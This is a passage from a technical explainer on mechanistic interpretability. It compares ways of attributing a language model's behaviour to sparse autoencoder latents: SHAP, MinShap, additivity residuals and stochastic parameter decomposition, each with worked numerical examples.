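Another approach, which takes less compute, is to calculate Shapley values for a simple classifier that takes the latents' activations as input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small with a dictionary of 32,768 latents in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise whether a film review was positive, then divided each classifier's output among the latents. To check the results, they edited 116 latents one at a time in the language model and measured how much each edit changed the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

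The size of a latent's SHAP value correlated only weakly with the size of the effect of changing that latent's activation at the final token, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural network. SHAP values didn't predict the direction of the effect at all. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them matches the model's behaviour.

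The attributions were also better at finding latents that had appeared than latents that had disappeared. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the latents whose activations had changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. When the researchers deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the area was 0.52, close to chance.

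This is a weak test of Shapley values themselves. The SHAP values divide the classifier's output, and the language model may not use the information that the classifier uses. Editing one latent at a time also resembles leave-one-out, and even exact Shapley values for the language model wouldn't match leave-one-out effects if the latents interacted. Calculating $v$ from real joint ablations would avoid the first problem but take much more compute.

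### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Researchers who want to know which latents they can discard need a different summary. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes the smallest of each feature's contributions instead of their average, which is the Shapley value. Its example is a chain of three variables in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ still have positive Shapley values of 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for $X_3$, because they are informative in the orders where they come before $X_3$. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly marks $X_1$ and $X_2$ as redundant.

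The method relies on a condition called null monotonicity. If a latent adds nothing when some set of latents is present, it must also add nothing when more latents are present. Under this condition, the smallest contribution is zero exactly when the leave-one-out credit is zero.

The backup network satisfies this condition. Latent $a$ contributes 1 on its own and 0 when $b$ is present, so its score is 0, and $b$'s score is 0 for the same reason. Both scores are correct in the sense that either latent can be removed while the other remains, but removing every latent with a score of 0 would eliminate the behaviour. Zheng and Raskutti assume that there is only one smallest set of variables that is enough to predict the outcome, whereas here there are two, $a$ alone and $b$ alone.

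The condition fails when two latents affect the output only together. If $y = ab$, latent $a$ adds 1 when $b$ is present and nothing when $b$ is absent. Its smallest contribution is 0, so MinShap labels it redundant, even though removing it when $b$ is present reduces the output to 0.

Zheng and Raskutti argue that null monotonicity is plausible for SAE latents because their effects may be roughly additive, but acknowledge that interactions or badly separated latents could violate it. They didn't test this, and their experiments instead select variables in statistical data sets. There, taking the minimum over many orders gave more stable selections than leave-one-out, which becomes unreliable when variables are strongly correlated and their importance has to be estimated from limited data. The advantage is probably smaller for ablations, since a researcher can measure a latent's leave-one-out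 effect on a prompt directly. The proof for MinShap also assumes that contributions are never negative, which isn't always true of latents.

### How closely effects add up

These choices matter more when latents interact strongly. If the latents' effects are nearly additive, leave-one-out, add-one-in and the Shapley value will all give similar results. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, an October 2026 study by Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala, measures these interactions directly.

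For each prompt, the team took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They drew 384 random subsets, giving each latent an even chance of being kept, and subtracted the contributions of the rest of the 16. The error term and the other latents stayed in place. They then fitted two models to the outputs from 256 of the subsets and tested them on the other 128. The additive model has a constant and one coefficient for each latent, applied only when that latent is present. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs, applied only when both latents are present.

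The study's main measure is the additivity residual, the share of the output's variance that the best model of a given kind can't explain. If $g(S)$ is the output when the latents in $S$ are kept and $\hat g_r(S)$ is the prediction of the best model with terms for up to $r$ latents at a time, then

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{mean}_S\,\bigl[g(S) - \hat g_r(S)\bigr]^2}{\text{variance}_S\; g(S)}$$

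For the two backups, the best additive model has a constant of 0.25 and a coefficient of 0.5 for each latent:

| Latents kept | Output | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the output is 0.1875, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is 1/3. A pairwise model fits all four outputs exactly, so $\text{SAR}_2$ is 0. Mutual dependence also gives an $\text{SAR}_1$ of 1/3, because squaring the errors removes the sign of the interaction. The pair's coefficient in the pairwise model does distinguish the two cases. It is −1 for the backups and +1 for mutual dependence.

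The main experiments covered six behaviours, including copying a name, subject-verb agreement and recalling facts, in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B). The team measured these with logits or logit differences rather than accuracy, which can create artificial interactions. The additive model's median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082 across the 18 settings, so it explained about 92% to 98% of the variance on a typical prompt.

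The team also tested whether this depends on the dictionary. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them (rotations) that span the same space and have the same total. The rotations had a higher median residual than the SAE's own latents in all 18 settings. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.120 against 0.022) but negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (0.066 against 0.065).

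The rotations preserve the average squared length of the edit, so larger edits don't explain the difference. But the difference could partly reflect how concentrated the effects are. If one latent had nearly all the effect, the output would depend on whether that latent was kept or removed, which an additive model can always fit. A rotation would spread that latent's effect over many vectors and could create interactions among them.

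Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions further. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs on held-out subsets, rose from an average of 0.978 with the additive model to 0.996 with the pairwise one, and it improved in every setting. The extra coefficients alone don't explain this, since a model with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms in place of the pairs did worse in all 18 settings.

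### Where additivity is weaker

Most of the 18 results come from fairly late layers, where less computation remains to create interactions. In Mistral-7B, the residual for copying was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. For recalling facts, it was between 0.17 and 0.28 at the earliest layer tested in each of the three models. The rotations showed a similar decline with depth, so part of the decline comes from the network rather than from better latents. In Gemma-3 1B, a smaller model, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20.

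Interactions were much stronger when the team combined steering directions. They took 16 published directions meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its rank fidelity was 0.587. Adding pairs to the model raised it to 0.779. Rank fidelity rose in ten of the 14 subjects but fell in the other four, including law, where it went from 0.51 to 0.42.

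These figures aren't directly comparable with the ablation results, because the steering experiment added directions instead of removing contributions and measured accuracy instead of logits. Each direction also acted at a different layer, so an earlier edit could change the effect of a later one. Still, the experiment shows the risk of choosing a combination of steering directions based on their separate effects.

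Even for ablations, a group with a low residual can still contain backups. Suppose 14 of the 16 latents each add 1 to the output independently, while the other two are perfect backups for each other, so removing either alone has no effect but removing both lowers the output by 1. The output's variance is $14 \times 0.25 + 0.1875 = 3.69$, and the backups leave 0.0625 of it unexplained. The residual is therefore only 0.017, near the bottom of the range the study found.

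Larger sets of backups are even easier to miss. If any one of the 16 latents could produce the whole output, only the subset that removes all of them would change it. A sample of 384 of the 65,536 subsets would include that one less than 1% of the time. Otherwise, the output would not vary across the sample, and the measured residual would be zero.

The study also chose latents by how strongly they fired and left every other latent in place, so a backup outside the 16 could compensate in every run without affecting the residual. The results support adding up single effects as a good approximation for a prompt's most active latents, particularly in late layers. They provide much less evidence about groups assembled because their members share a label or a decoder direction, or because conditional co-ablation suggested that one replaces another. Redundancy is the reason for testing those latents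 together, so their joint effect needs to be measured.

### Removable in any combination

Instead of dividing credit, some researchers sort components into those a network needs on a given input and those it doesn't. A common test is to remove all the supposedly unimportant components at once and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter standard, under which the unimportant components must be removable in any combination, fully or partially.

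The difference appears when components cancel. Let $y = a - b + c$ with all activations at 1, so the output is 1. Removing $a$ and $b$ together leaves the output at 1, so a circuit containing only $c$ would have perfect faithfulness. But removing $a$ alone lowers the output to 0, and removing $b$ alone raises it to 2. By the stricter standard, all three components are important.

When two latents back each other up, as in $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$, either one can count as unimportant under the standard, but not both, because removing both changes the output. A method that also looks for the smallest set of important components will keep only one of them, as the learned masks described earlier do. The Shapley value gives both latents the same share, but it doesn't identify a set that is enough to preserve the output.

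Bushnaq and colleagues apply the standard to a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. A second network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, an average of 205 of which were important at each token.

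Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts, so the method samples them with random masks, a technique from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Each subcomponent is multiplied by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If $g = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If $g = 0.6$, it falls between 0.6 and 1. The researchers run the network with the masked weights and train the subcomponents and their importances so that the output stays close to the original. In the cancellation example, a random mask on $a$ and $b$ gives an output of $1 + r_a - r_b$, which varies between 0 and 2 and so reveals that the two matter.

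The test is this strict because explanations that have nothing to do with the network can pass weaker tests. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the data set, each built to reproduce the right output for that text alone. The decomposition would be perfect on every text with all the other components switched off, but it would just be a lookup table, and switching some of the others back on would ruin the output. If a decomposition passes the strict test, a researcher can combine the important components for two inputs, and the combined set will still work on both.

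Random masks can miss combinations that do serious damage, because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Random masks would typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the parts that lower it would shift it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also train against masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

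The decomposition does fairly well on the random test but only partly passes the adversarial one. With random masks, the average loss on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.84. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst mask, but 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can change the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should need to survive every mask. In a network that stores many features in superposition, each inactive part adds a little interference, and an unrestricted search could keep all the interference that pushes in one direction and remove the rest. To make this harder, they require the search to use the same mask for many texts. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform. For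 example, a researcher who removes the parts a model uses for biology needs its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same, but doesn't need protection against a mask tuned to the noise in a single sentence.
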